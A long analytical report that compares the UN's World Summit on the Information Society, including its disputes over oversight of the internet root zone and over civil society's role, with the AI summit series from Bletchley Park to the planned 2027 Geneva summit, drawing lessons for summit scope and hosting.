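# What two decades of information society summits teach AI safety diplomacy

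## The internet summits, the AI summits and the terms for comparing them

The World Summit on the Information Society (WSIS) was a United Nations (UN) summit on how all countries, including poor ones, could share in the benefits of computers and the internet, and on who should govern the internet. World leaders met in Geneva in December 2003 and in Tunis in November 2005, and the UN General Assembly reviewed the results in 2015 and 2025. At the AI summits, governments, companies and researchers have discussed the risks and uses of artificial intelligence, first at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023 and then in Seoul, Paris and New Delhi.

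Both series of summits addressed a technology that crosses borders and that a few companies and one or two governments largely control. The internet series began twenty years earlier, so its results are already visible. By 2025 the internet had a yearly UN forum, a set of development goals and a working technical body, but no treaty on who runs it.

### The World Summit on the Information Society

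Tunisia proposed the summit in 1998 to the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for telecommunications. According to the ITU's *What is the World Summit on the Information Society (WSIS)?*, the General Assembly endorsed the plan in Resolution 56/183 of 21 December 2001. The ITU led the preparations, and its governing council had already decided to split the summit into two phases. Only about one billion people, 16 percent of the world's population, were online at the time, as Robert Opp of the UN Development Programme recalled in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Shaping the Future*.

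Each phase produced two texts. The contents list in ITU's *WSIS Outcome Documents* (2005) gives an idea of how the work fell between them:

- The Geneva Declaration of Principles (2003) sets out a common vision of the "information society" and its key principles.
- The Geneva Plan of Action (2003) adds goals, targets and "action lines", the fields of work that UN agencies then took on.
- The Tunis Commitment (2005) reaffirms the Geneva principles.
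- The Tunis Agenda for the Information Society (2005) deals with money for development, internet governance and follow-up.

Governments could not agree at Geneva on who should control and manage the internet, so they left the section on internet governance for Tunis and asked the UN Secretary-General to appoint a working group. The Working Group on Internet Governance (2005) defined internet governance as the shared principles, rules, procedures and programmes through which governments, companies and civil society shape how the internet develops and how people use it. The definition covers spam, security and the cost of connections as well as domain names and IP addresses.

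*Political Oversight of ICANN* (Mueller, Klein and colleagues, 2005), a briefing for the Tunis negotiators, distinguished narrow from broad oversight. Narrow oversight meant supervising ICANN, the body that coordinates internet names and addresses. Broad oversight meant the authority to set global policy on everything else, from privacy to intellectual property. The United States alone exercised narrow oversight, and no formal mechanism existed for broad oversight.

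The Tunis Agenda left that arrangement in place. It created the Internet Governance Forum (IGF), a yearly UN meeting that is open to governments, companies, civil society and technical experts and makes no decisions. It also promised "enhanced cooperation", a phrase it never defined, to give governments an equal role in internet public policy. The latest review ended on 17 December 2025, when the General Assembly adopted Resolution 80/173 by consensus. The resolution asks for another review in 2035, according to IISD, a research institute on sustainable development.

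### How a computer looks up a domain name

The quarrel over narrow oversight concerned a short computer file, the root zone. Computers find one another on the internet by number, the IP address, while people use names such as www.example.com. The domain name system translates names into numbers. Conrad (2020), in *Brief Overview of the Root Server System*, goes through the steps for a computer that starts with no stored answers:

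1. The browser passes the name www.example.com to a resolver, a program that an internet provider usually runs for its customers.
2. The resolver sends the question to a root server, whose address came with its software. The root server has no address for the website. It replies with a referral, which is a list of the servers that know about names ending in .com.
3. The resolver puts the same question to one of the .com servers and receives another referral, this time to the servers for example.com.
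4. A server for example.com supplies the IP address. The resolver gives it to the browser and keeps a copy for the next person who asks.

The root zone is the list used in step 2. It has about 1,450 entries, one for each top-level domain, which is the last part of a name, such as .com, .org or a country code like .fr for France. Each entry gives the addresses of the servers that list the names under that domain. About 350 million domain names fall under these top-level domains.

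Resolvers don't consult the root servers for every request, because they keep copies of earlier answers. Jeff Osborn, whose organisation runs one of the root servers, explained this in 2024 to the Governmental Advisory Committee (GAC), through which governments advise the internet's naming authority. In his talk, published as APNIC's *The DNS root server system gets surprisingly few queries* (2025), he estimated that one request in every 5,000 to 10,000 reaches a root server. He also stressed that the twelve organisations that run the root servers deliver the list but have no say over its contents.

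The list still matters because every stored copy began with it and eventually expires. *The Root of the DNS* (Huston, 2025) considers what would happen if all the root servers became unreachable. Lookups would keep working for a while from stored copies, then gradually fail as the copies expired. When a resolver asks about a top-level domain that is not on the list, the root server answers that the name does not exist. Whoever decides what goes on the list therefore decides which top-level domains exist and who runs them.

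### Who could change the list in 2003

Accounts of the period often have the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN) editing the root zone, and Mueller and colleagues list this among its tasks. ICANN's part was in fact smaller. It is a California non-profit, founded in 1998 to coordinate domain names and network addresses. Under a contract with the US Department of Commerce it carried out the IANA functions, the clerical work of keeping the internet's central registries of names, addresses and technical codes. (The initials stand for Internet Assigned Numbers Authority.)

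The March 2003 contract (ICANN, 2003) had a price of zero dollars. It required ICANN to receive requests from the operators of top-level domains, handle routine updates, and investigate and make recommendations on any request to create a domain or transfer one to a new operator. It expressly did not allow ICANN to authorise a new domain or a change of operator.

Verisign, the American company that ran .com, maintained the file itself. From 1998 to 2016, Verisign and its predecessor, Network Solutions, edited the file, published it and sent it to the root server operators, according to *Verisign Cooperative Agreement* by the Commerce Department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA). The company could not act alone either. *Amendment 11 to Cooperative Agreement Between NSI and U.S. Government* (1998) required it to request written direction from a US official before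 making or rejecting any change, and gave the official ten working days to reply.

If the operator of .fr wanted to add a server, it applied to ICANN, which checked the request and forwarded it to the Commerce Department. Once the department approved it, Verisign changed the file.

Washington regarded its step as a formality. NTIA (2014) called the role "clerical and administrative" and reported that it answered every request within 24 hours. There were 47 requests to change the file in November 2014. But every other country with its own domain relied on an entry that no one could change without Washington's approval, and no treaty governed how Washington used that power. The Working Group on Internet Governance opened its list of priority issues with "Unilateral control by the United States Government". Mueller and colleagues objected that the Commerce Department negotiated with ICANN and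 Verisign in private, and they thought the American privilege encouraged other governments to seek the same rights.

In June 2005, five months before the Tunis summit, the US government announced that it would "maintain its historic role in authorizing changes" to the internet's root zone file, in a statement reproduced on CircleID, an internet industry site. It gave up that role in 2016. Verisign still maintains the file, now under an agreement with ICANN.

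### Binding and non-binding, multilateral and multistakeholder

A binding text creates obligations under international law for the states that ratify it. One example is the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which set out to end the production of chemicals that damage the ozone layer. A non-binding text records what its signatories intend, and a government that ignores it breaks no law. The Geneva Declaration of Principles and the other three WSIS texts are non-binding. The contracts behind the root zone belong in neither group because they bound ICANN and Verisign under American law, and the United States was the only government that was a party to them.

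In a multilateral process, governments decide. Resolution 56/183 followed this pattern by recommending that an intergovernmental committee prepare WSIS (Digital Watch, *World Summit on the Information Society (A/RES/56/183)*, 2002).

A multistakeholder process brings together governments, companies, civil society and technical experts. In the Working Group on Internet Governance, for example, 40 members from governments, the private sector and civil society took part on an equal footing. But the group could only make proposals, and governments negotiated the outcome at Tunis.

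The word "multistakeholder" thus covers arrangements with and without equal say, and people who want equal say tend to put an adverb before it. In July 2026 the Swiss minister Albert Rösti, speaking for about forty countries at a UN meeting on AI, asked for a process that was "genuinely multi-stakeholder", in Swissinfo's wording (*Swiss minister calls for 'genuinely multi-stakeholder' process in AI governance*, 2026).

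### The AI summits, the safety institutes and the UN bodies

The AI summits have no founding treaty or permanent secretariat. A national government hosts each one and has largely chosen the guests and the agenda. Britain began the series at Bletchley Park with a focus on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the day, and later hosts widened the subject. Velasco, Martinet and colleagues (2025), in *The Future of the AI Summit Series*, credit the first two meetings with a declaration on the safety of advanced AI, voluntary safety commitments from leading companies and an international scientific report, all non-binding. They also call the series "improvised" and recommend a small core team to stay on from one host to the next. The fifth summit will take place in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027 under the theme "Bridging Innovation and Trust", according to the Swiss Federal Office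 of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026).

AI safety institutes are government-backed bodies that test advanced AI models, for example to see whether they can help with cyberattacks. The British and American governments announced theirs at the time of the Bletchley summit, other governments followed, and the institutes formed an international network. In 2025 the British and American institutes both dropped "safety" from their names, and the British one became the AI Security Institute. "AI safety institute" is still the usual name for such bodies. Their closest counterpart on the internet side is the technical work of ICANN, but ICANN's staff keep a shared system running, while the institutes examine companies' products.

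The UN has set up two AI bodies of its own. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who report evidence but make no policy recommendations. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a meeting for all member states, first held in Geneva in July 2026. La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026) reports that several thousand people from more than 170 countries attended. The WSIS review of December 2025 formally welcomed both bodies, linking the internet summits to the UN's work on AI. Also in July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to found a separate World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO).

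### The two series side by side

The table counts years from the first summit in each series. The first internet summit opened on 10 December 2003 and the first AI summit on 1 November 2023.

| Year of the series | Internet | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Before the first summit | 1998: Tunisia proposes a summit; ICANN begins work; US officials gain approval over root zone changes. December 2001: the General Assembly endorses the summit | June 2023: Britain announces a summit |
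| 1st | 10–12 December 2003: WSIS, Geneva. November 2004: the Working Group on Internet Governance first meets | November 2023: Bletchley Park summit; Britain and the US announce safety institutes. May 2024: Seoul summit |
| 2nd | June 2005: the working group reports. 16–18 November 2005: WSIS, Tunis | February 2025: Paris summit |
| 3rd | 2006: the IGF meets for the first time | February 2026: New Delhi summit. July 2026: first Global Dialogue, Geneva; 29 countries sign the WAICO agreement, Shanghai |
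| 4th | 2007: the IGF meets for the second time | 21–22 June 2027: Geneva summit (planned) |
| 13th | December 2015: first ten-year review. October 2016: the US gives up its approval of root zone changes | |
| 23rd | 17 December 2025: second ten-year review | |

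## Choosing who calls a summit and what it covers

Whoever calls a summit usually decides who attends and what it covers, and both choices limit what it can achieve. The UN convened the internet summit, so every member state had a seat and could raise almost any subject. The governments that host the AI summits don't have to admit everyone or take up every subject.

### How a telecommunications agency came to lead WSIS

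The idea for WSIS came from telecommunications officials. In autumn 1998, the ITU's member states met in Minneapolis for their four-yearly conference. At Tunisia's suggestion, they adopted Resolution 73, asking the ITU's secretary-general to raise the idea of a world summit with the heads of the other UN agencies. They reasoned that telecommunications were central to the emerging "information society". The ITU had already drawn up the plan when the General Assembly endorsed it in 2001.

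The choice of agency mattered because governments work with the ITU through their telecommunications ministries and regulators. These officials were used to settling matters such as telephone country codes with other governments, but the internet had developed largely outside that system.

The two phases were a compromise over the venue. Switzerland, where the ITU has its headquarters, and Tunisia both offered to host, and the ITU's council accepted both offers. Tunis was an awkward choice because the Tunisian government imprisoned people for what they wrote online, and press freedom groups protested against the host during the second phase. But the second phase let negotiators postpone whatever they couldn't settle in Geneva to a fixed date.

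### How an agenda about access turned into a fight about ICANN

The General Assembly's mandate was about spreading the benefits of information technology to poorer countries. It neither mentioned domain names nor ruled them out. At a regional preparatory meeting in Beirut in February 2003, the governments of western Asia declared that a suitable international organisation should be responsible for root directories and domain names. During the rest of the year, governments including Brazil, China, India and South Africa pressed for a larger role for states.

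Their complaint was older than WSIS, but governments could only advise at ICANN, while at a UN summit a country with no say over the root zone had the same formal standing as the United States. The other main dispute left at the end of 2003 was over money for development. Governments referred it, as they did internet governance, to an expert group that would report before Tunis.

Internet governance then dominated the talks before Tunis and drew attention away from the development goals that had justified the summit. But the dispute also led to the Internet Governance Forum. A convener that has to admit everyone can't easily keep a subject off the agenda, especially when one state holds a power that many others resent.

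### Bletchley Park, November 2023

Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, called the first AI summit for 1 and 2 November 2023 and named it the AI Safety Summit. According to *Austragung eines KI-Gipfels in der Schweiz* (2026), a discussion paper the Swiss foreign ministry (EDA) prepared for the cabinet, Sunak wanted to draw attention to the rapid development of AI and its safety risks.

Britain kept the meeting small, capping attendance at 100 people, according to *France's AI Action Summit*, an analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. The guests on the first day were 27 countries and the European Union. They included the United States and China, the largest European economies, and a few developing countries such as Kenya, Rwanda and Chile, according to the full list in Velasco and colleagues. Sunak invited China despite objections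 from within his own party.

Britain and its 28 guests signed the Bletchley Declaration on the opening day. They recognised that the most capable AI models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm" and agreed to study the risks together and meet again, but they accepted no limits on what anyone could build. On the second day a smaller group of leaders, without China, agreed a further statement on testing models for safety.

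### Seoul, May 2024

South Korea and Britain co-hosted the second summit on 21 and 22 May 2024. They kept the Bletchley format, with one session for ministers and another for a smaller group of leaders, who met by video. The EDA paper describes the event as smaller, with lower-ranking participants. Only ten countries and the EU signed the leaders' declaration, and most of the signatories were Western. Ministers from a wider group agreed a separate statement. China took part in the ministers' session but signed neither text.

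The hosts put innovation and inclusion on the agenda alongside safety. The best-known result was a promise by AI companies from North America, Europe, the Middle East and Asia to set out how they would manage the risks of their most advanced models.

### Paris, February 2025

France made the summit larger and changed its subject. President Emmanuel Macron renamed it the AI Action Summit, and on 10 and 11 February 2025 he hosted more than 1,000 participants from over 100 countries, including several dozen heads of state. The themes were investment, culture and creativity, the environment, and access to AI for all countries. CSIS judged that Macron wanted to convey optimism about AI, and that the large guest list made consensus harder to reach but helped France attract investors. France announced commitments of more than €109 billion for its AI sector.

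In the short final declaration, on "inclusive and sustainable artificial intelligence for people and the planet", the signatories supported wider access to AI, a good outcome for workers, sustainable AI and international cooperation. They agreed to launch a platform and incubator for public interest AI and to set up a network of observatories on AI and jobs. They also agreed to do more about AI's environmental impact, but made no substantial commitments on it. The signatories included China and India but not the United States or Britain. CSIS counts 61 countries and regional blocs that signed, while *Global AI governance at a crossroads*, an opinion article by Nawar, an economist at Cairo University, counts 58 countries.

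The two governments refused for different reasons. A British spokesperson told the *Financial Times* that the statement "didn't provide enough practical clarity on global governance" and did too little to address the harder questions of national security. Britain wanted more on the subjects of its own summit. According to press reports, the United States objected to the text's emphasis on multilateralism and its references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment. JD Vance, the US vice president, warned in Paris that hasty legislation could kill AI, and criticised European laws on online content and data protection.

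A narrower text might have satisfied Britain, but one that addressed international rules at all seems less likely to have satisfied the United States, where a new administration with a different view of AI regulation had taken office three weeks earlier. It would therefore be unfair to blame only the scope France chose.

### New Delhi, February 2026

India called its event the AI Impact Summit and gave it the motto "AI for All". The Indian broadcaster NDTV put participation at nearly 300,000, compared with the 100 people allowed into Bletchley Park. Bernard Maissen, the Swiss official who runs communications policy, told NDTV it was important that a country in the "Global South" was hosting the series for the first time.

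Nawar reports that 86 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed the New Delhi declaration. The declaration was entirely voluntary and dealt largely with digital infrastructure and social inclusion. The summit also brought announcements of more than $250 billion in infrastructure investment.

According to Nawar, the United States refused to sign the Paris statement because it saw the statement as an opening for supranational constraints, and signed the New Delhi text because that text offered only soft coordination. The Paris statement was not binding either, so the American worry must have been about where it might lead. Inclusion can't have been the decisive objection, since the New Delhi text also dealt with inclusion.

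### From catastrophic risk to investment

Digital Watch's *Weekly #251 AI Summit in Geneva* (2026) describes how the focus of AI summits shifted from existential risk at Bletchley Park to a balance of innovation and security in Seoul, an economic and social view in Paris, and development and inclusion in New Delhi. Each time, the agenda reflected the host's priorities. France wanted investment in its AI industry, and India wanted technology and infrastructure for developing countries.

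WSIS began with access to technology and ended up in an argument over who controls the internet, because the countries without control could put it on the agenda. The AI summits began with the dangers of systems that a handful of companies control and moved towards access and investment, because the hosts set their own agendas and had more to gain from those subjects than from a dispute with the United States or China.

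One argument for the wider agenda is that most governments have no frontier AI company to regulate, so a summit that discusses only the risks of frontier AI gives them little reason to come. But the models were becoming more capable throughout this period, and CSIS noted in 2025 that the risks and the need for safeguards had grown with them.

### The Oxford Martin proposals

Shortly before the Paris summit, Velasco and colleagues wrote a memo for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative on how to run the series with less improvisation. They drew on a workshop with people who had organised the earlier summits, and one of the memo's main co-authors, Henry de Zoete, had led the British government's work on Bletchley. The memo therefore benefits from inside knowledge, but some of its praise for the first two summits comes from people who helped to run them.

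It compares options for five parts of a summit series:

| Part | Options | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Hosting | Fixed rotation among core countries, as in the G7; bidding and a vote; rotation among regions; joint hosting, as in Seoul | Bidding, with rotation among regions where feasible |
| Secretariat | The host does most of the work; a small core team stays on; a permanent independent office | A small core team that stays on |
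| Participants | The host chooses; fixed membership criteria; a core group plus guests; open to all countries | Two tracks, one for a core group and one for a wider group |
| Agenda | The host decides; parallel working groups; three successive hosts plan together; a steering committee | Three successive hosts plan together, with a committee of core countries |
| Frequency | Yearly, with continuing work in between; about every six months; yearly, with interim meetings | Yearly, with interim meetings of ministers and technical experts |

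The memo's main proposal has two tracks. Track 1 would deal only with advanced AI, roughly what others call frontier AI. Its members would qualify by criteria such as national AI capability, legal authority over leading developers, or a concentration of expert talent. The provisional list has 15 countries and the EU, including the United States, China, India, Britain and the United Arab Emirates. The leading companies would also take part, perhaps as observers. Track 2 would include many more countries and discuss how AI can serve the public interest, with an agenda set by the host.

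The argument for this split is that a small group can reach specific agreements, while countries with fewer resources already have the UN for broader questions. The memo concedes that a select group would lose legitimacy with those outside it. Its provisional list includes no African or Latin American country, although Brazil, Chile, Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda all attended Bletchley. With this list, Track 1 would start with fewer developing countries than the summit it was meant to build on.

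The proposal also included a timetable. Within six months, the countries involved would name hosts for the next three summits and begin setting up a secretariat. Within a year, they would settle the rules for participation and for handing over between hosts.

### What happened after the memo

The choice of hosts has become more orderly, though not in the way the memo proposed. While in Paris for the 2025 summit, the Swiss minister Albert Rösti suggested that Geneva could host in 2026 (Swissinfo's *Swiss government minister proposes AI summit in Switzerland*). India became the 2026 host. In June 2025 the Swiss government said it was interested in hosting in 2027 and would work with India on the preparations (Swiss Federal Council's *Switzerland to host a global summit on artificial intelligence in 2027* (2025)). It confirmed its offer in January 2026, with the funding in place and the final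 decision to be made at the New Delhi summit (Swiss Federal Council's *AI Summit 2027* (2026)).

In New Delhi, President Guy Parmelin announced the Geneva summit and said that Switzerland would work with the United Arab Emirates, the host for 2028 (Swissinfo (2026)). This gave the Emirates about two years' notice, as the memo recommended. Swiss officials told a workshop in May 2026 that Japan had also expressed interest in hosting (Global Network Initiative's *Collective Stewardship* (2026)). Hosting has alternated between Europe and Asia since the start, though no rule requires it.

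The memo envisaged a vote by the Track 1 members to choose the host, but countries have volunteered instead. Under the memo's rules, only Track 1 members could bid. Switzerland, which has taken on the fifth summit, was not on the provisional list of members and would have had to qualify first.

The other recommendations have fared less well:

- **Focus.** The memo's central advice was to keep advanced AI as the core subject. Paris and New Delhi both chose broader themes, and neither split its participants into the proposed two tracks.
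- **Secretariat.** In May 2026 the Swiss officials were still considering how to institutionalise the series without duplicating the UN's Global Dialogue.
- **Planning across hosts.** Switzerland has worked with India before it and the Emirates after it. This resembles the proposed group of three hosts, but each host has still chosen its own theme.
- **Frequency.** The summits have settled into a slower rhythm, with 12 months between Paris and New Delhi and 16 between New Delhi and Geneva.

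Two tracks might not have prevented the split in Paris. Britain might have signed a separate Track 1 text on advanced AI, since it had asked for more on governance and security, but the American objection would have applied even more strongly to such a text. Weeks before the summit, Velasco and colleagues had warned that political will would matter more than any particular structure, and the outcome supported them.

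### Plans for Geneva, June 2027

The Swiss government set its goals for the summit in August 2026. The Swiss Federal Council's *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) lists two priorities: AI as a driver of prosperity for all, and trustworthy, responsible and safe use of AI. The government wants partnerships and joint initiatives that last beyond the event. It appointed Fabiola Gianotti as its delegate to coordinate the work. Gianotti is a physicist who directed CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, from 2016 to 2025.

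Rösti's ministry, which covers the environment, transport, energy and communications, leads the government's preparations. It estimates the cost of the main event at about 6 million Swiss francs. Sponsors may contribute, but the government says their money will not influence the agenda or the political results. The Swiss Federal Office of Communications has chosen the Palexpo exhibition centre as the venue and is inviting companies, researchers and civil society to a series of preparatory events called "Road to Geneva". The *Geneva 2027 AI Summit Roadmap* (2026), from the Swiss foundation ICT4Peace, summarises a consultation in which respondents repeatedly asked for openness about who sets the agenda and how the organisers select participants.

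Swiss ministers have described the purpose of the summit in different ways. In New Delhi, Parmelin said that Geneva would focus on international law and commonly accepted global rules, and urged smaller nations to organise so that a few major powers would not govern AI alone (BOOM's *Swiss President Announces Geneva As 2027 AI Impact Summit Host*). In September, Rösti told an industry forum in Bern that the main goal was to show that Switzerland is the best place to invest in AI projects. He also spoke of international cooperation on regulation, but put it under the "trust" half of the theme (Netzwoche's *Bundesrat Albert Rösti und Digitalswitzerland machen die Schweiz fit für den KI-Gipfel*, 2026).

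Many Swiss politicians want more than this. In autumn 2026, members of parliament from all parliamentary groups called for the summit to focus on global AI risks (Schurter, 2026, in *Bundesrat Rösti will schwache KI-Regulierung*). Pressure also came from abroad in September, when 22 heads of state and government urged stricter international oversight of the most capable AI systems (Reich, 2026, in *Drei-Punkte-Plan formuliert*).

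In a *Parldigi direkt* column for the technology news site Inside IT, the Green member of parliament Gerhard Andrey (2026) argued that the summit needs to produce an international basis for handling extreme risks, like those that exist for nuclear energy and for banks whose failure would endanger the financial system. Andrey also asked for standards and independent testing, because developers still largely test their own models. He suggested that Geneva could do for AI what Basel does for banking, by serving as the place where countries negotiate the rules for the largest risks.

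As of December 2026, the Swiss government recommends that parliament accept a cross-party motion, which Andrey supports, for a more ambitious summit with the necessary funds. But it opposes another motion, from the Social Democrat Linda de Ventura and 14 co-signatories, calling for it to use the Geneva summit to start a process towards a binding international agreement on severe risks from highly capable AI. Inside IT's *Bundesrat lehnt ersten Vorstoss zum KI-Gipfel ab* (2026) reports that the government partly shares the concern behind this motion.

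### Signs that a scope is failing

The most familiar warning sign is a text nobody could object to. A simple test is what any signatory would have to do differently the next day. Bletchley was also weak by that test, but governments as far apart as the United States and China at least acknowledged a particular danger there. The New Delhi declaration had almost three times as many signatories and a much broader subject, but the number of signatures is poor evidence of success when signing commits governments to nothing.

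A leading power's refusal to sign is also a bad sign, but how to read it depends on the reason. In Paris, Britain complained that the text was empty, while the United States feared the obligations it might impose. Conversely, the United States accepted the Tunis Agenda in 2005 because it left American control of the internet's root zone in place. An organiser who treats the strongest state's signature as the goal will tend to remove whatever that state dislikes, which may be the issue the summit was called to address.

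A summit's scope has changed when the people who still work on its founding question have to meet outside it, whatever the event's title. At Paris, safety had almost vanished from the official documents, but researchers discussed the loss of human control over advanced AI at some of the roughly 100 side events. Many companies had by then written the safety plans they promised in Seoul, but none presented its plan at the summit, and they used the stage to show new products.

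Participants may also start to doubt that the series is worth continuing. After Paris, some European officials told CSIS that they were considering asking for no more summits, and would rather put their effort into existing bodies such as the UN's. At the Swiss workshop in May 2026, Latin American participants complained of "summit proliferation".

Geneva's scope could cause the same difficulty. Prosperity for all and safe use of AI together cover nearly everything a government might want to say about the technology, and the Swiss communications office describes the framework as deliberately open to accommodate new developments. That flexibility is useful seven months before the event, but by June the hosts will have to choose a particular risk or rule for governments to agree on. Otherwise, the guests will each bring their own subject, as they did to WSIS.

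## Deciding what part companies and civil society play

Once a host has settled on a subject, it has to decide what role to give companies and civil society, which includes campaign groups, universities, professional associations and other non-profit organisations. Both can attend and comment as observers, act as advisers whose proposals governments are free to ignore, or draft the text alongside governments. The internet meetings tried all three roles.

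| Role | Where | What came out |
|---|---|---|
| Observer | WSIS, 2002–2005 | Four texts that governments negotiated, and a separate declaration by civil society |
| Adviser | Working Group on Internet Governance, 2004–2005; sounding board, 2025 | A definition of internet governance that governments took into the Tunis Agenda; a review text that they adopted by consensus |
| Co-drafter | NETmundial, São Paulo, 2014 | A non-binding statement, to which three governments and a group of civil society organisations objected |

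### Observers at WSIS

The UN has no standing rules for its summits, so governments wrote a set for WSIS at the first preparatory meeting in July 2002. Under Rule 55, accredited organisations could sit in on public meetings. They could speak on questions in which they had "special competence", if the chair invited them and the meeting agreed. *The Unbearable Lightness of Full Participation in a Global Context* (Cammaerts and Carpentier, 2005) reports that an earlier draft would have opened more meetings to these organisations, but some governments opposed it.

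In practice, observers could take part more than the rules provided for. According to ITU's *The multi-stakeholder participation in WSIS and its written and unwritten rules*, they usually had 45 minutes a day to speak, which business, civil society and international organisations shared equally. The secretariat also listed their written comments on each paragraph after those of governments, so that negotiators could borrow wording. Some governments suggested giving companies and civil society seats on the committee that steered the talks, but others refused. Germany and Canada got round the rules by including civil society members in their own delegations.

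Cammaerts and Carpentier counted 102 civil society organisations at the first preparatory meeting and 453 at the Geneva summit. Only 40 attended all three preparatory meetings and the summit. Despite their numbers, these groups had little control, even over who spoke for them. They voted for speakers from Kenya and Brazil to address the opening session, but the ITU appointed the president of the World Blind Union instead.

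The official texts left out many proposals from civil society groups, so the groups wrote their own text, the WSIS Civil Society Plenary's *Shaping Information Societies for Human Needs* (2003). They adopted it unanimously two days before the summit opened, too late to change what governments had negotiated, and intended it partly as material for later UN discussions. The organisers posted it on the summit website, which GISWatch's *Shaping information societies for human needs* describes as a precedent for a UN conference.

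### Fights over accreditation and access

Governments also decided who could be an observer. In 2003 the summit's organisers excluded Reporters Without Borders, a press freedom group, for what they called administrative reasons. EDRi's *Reporters sans frontieres banned from WSIS* (2003) traces the exclusion to a protest the group held that March, when Libya became chair of the UN Human Rights Commission. The UN had responded by banning the group from all meetings for a year. In response to its exclusion from the summit, the group launched a pirate radio station near Geneva, and the French authorities forced it off the air the next day, according to IFEX's *Radio Non Grata forced off the air* (2003).

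Human Rights in China, a campaign group based in New York, failed to get accreditation in either phase of WSIS. In 2005 the secretariat said the group's file was incomplete because it had not named its anonymous donors, although it had supplied an auditor's letter confirming that it received no direct government money. The United States proposed accrediting it anyway. China then objected to any discussion of organisations not on the secretariat's list, and won the vote by 52 to 35, with 35 abstentions. This account comes from *China blocks open discussion at WSIS with procedural maneuvering*, a joint statement by the human rights federation FIDH and the excluded group. WSIS had no appeal procedure, although the UN's general rules for non-governmental organisations provide for one.

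Accredited organisations could still lose access when the bargaining became serious. In September 2005, less than two months before the Tunis summit, governments excluded companies and civil society from several drafting groups. Capdevila (2005), in *Activists Denounce "Erosion" of NGO Participation in Summit*, reported that Russia and China opposed their presence, and that Brazil had a company representative removed from the room. Sources close to the Brazilian delegation said Brazil did not want to discuss internet governance in front of large corporations with an interest in the outcome, such as Microsoft. Civil society groups replied that the committee was also losing their expertise. Observers returned for the final negotiations in Tunis but could speak only on the first day.

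### The host's treatment of critics in Tunis

The Tunisian government made it hard for its critics to take part in the summit. On 11 November 2005, attackers beat and stabbed Christophe Boltanski, a French journalist, in a heavily policed part of Tunis. *Libération* had published his article on the country's human rights record the day before. Airport officials turned back Robert Ménard, the head of Reporters Without Borders, although he had a visa and accreditation. The Committee to Protect Journalists' *Night in Tunisia* (2005) also describes security men looking over people's shoulders in the summit's internet café.

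Many Tunisian human rights organisations could not attend the summit because the government denied them legal status. They planned a parallel Citizens' Summit with foreign groups, but the hotel cancelled their booking. On 14 November several dozen plainclothes police kept the organisers out of the Goethe Institute, the German cultural centre, and knocked some of them down. The police also turned away staff of Human Rights Watch (2005), which held a panel on censorship inside the official venue that same day. Members of government-approved Tunisian organisations dominated the questions and praised the government.

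At the opening ceremony, Tunisian television cut away just before Samuel Schmid, the Swiss president, criticised UN members that imprison people for what they write online.

The UN's agreement with the host did not cover events outside the summit premises, including those in the exhibition area. An AI summit will have the same gap unless the organisers obtain a promise that covers visas, side events and independent meetings in the city.

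### "Respective roles" in the Tunis Agenda

The Tunis Agenda gave governments, companies and civil society separate roles. Paragraph 35 makes authority over internet public policy "the sovereign right of States". It recognises the private sector's important role in the technical and economic development of the internet, and an important role for civil society, especially at community level. Diplomats came to call this division "respective roles". Because it gave companies and civil society no share in policy decisions, any government that wanted to negotiate without them could cite it.

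### NETmundial

Documents leaked in 2013 by Edward Snowden, a former intelligence contractor, showed that the US National Security Agency had intercepted the calls and messages of Brazil's president, Dilma Rousseff. She criticised mass surveillance at the UN that September. In October, after a visit from Fadi Chehadé, the head of ICANN, Brazil announced a global meeting on internet governance. The meeting, called NETmundial, took place in São Paulo on 23 and 24 April 2014.

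Brown, Esterhuysen and Betancourt (2016), in *Extracting lessons from NETmundial*, reconstructed how the participants wrote the text, using records, interviews and a survey. They wrote for APC, a network of civil society organisations, and one of their research team had sat on the committee that produced the first draft. The main steps were as follows:

1. From 14 February to 8 March, anyone could send in proposals online. The organisers received 188.
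2. An executive committee from government, business, civil society, academia and the technical community wrote a draft. It kept points that many people had raised and that seemed likely to win consensus, but did not publish these criteria.
3. From 15 to 21 April, 280 contributors posted 1,370 comments on the draft.
4. In São Paulo, 1,229 participants from 97 countries could queue at four microphones: one for governments and international organisations, one for business, one for civil society, and one for technical and academic experts. The chairs took each queue in turn, then a remote speaker, and everyone had two minutes.
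5. Two small groups revised the text on a screen. Observers could watch but were not supposed to speak.
6. On the last day, a high-level committee of ministers and representatives of the other groups made further changes.
7. Two participants read the text aloud, and the chair, Virgílio Almeida, proposed adopting it by acclamation.

The process took about six months. WSIS had taken more than three years from its first preparatory meeting to the Tunis summit, though it dealt with far more issues.

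The sixth step was the weak point. ICANN used it to soften a passage on separating its policy work from the clerical IANA functions. The committee deleted some text on mass surveillance at the request of the US government. A French amendment linked limits on internet companies' liability for their users' actions to economic growth, which critics read as a reference to enforcing copyright. Brazil wanted a mention of "respective roles", and the final version includes one but adds that people should interpret those roles "in a flexible manner", which APC welcomed.

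Almeida heard the objections to the NETmundial text only after the applause. They went into the record, but the text did not change. According to the transcript, NETmundial's *Closing Session* (2014), the Russian delegate complained that nobody had explained how the organisers chose the committee, and said Russia would not consider implementing the text. India's delegate had received the revised draft only a short time earlier and had no mandate to accept it. India would have preferred a chairman's summary. Cuba wanted more about the UN Charter and the role of states, and complained that the text did not mention the WSIS agreements, although the version just read out did. A group of civil society organisations regretted the weak wording on surveillance and the absence of net neutrality, the principle that internet providers should treat all traffic alike.

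India's complaint is the one a future organiser could most easily avoid. A diplomat can't consult several ministries in an afternoon, and 58 percent of the participants who answered the survey wanted a second round of comments on the final text. Only 27 percent thought the drafting groups represented everyone equally. In a computer comparison of the submissions with the final statement, government submissions were the closest to it and academic submissions the furthest away. Similar wording is weak evidence of influence, though, because many government papers repeat phrases that other governments have already accepted.

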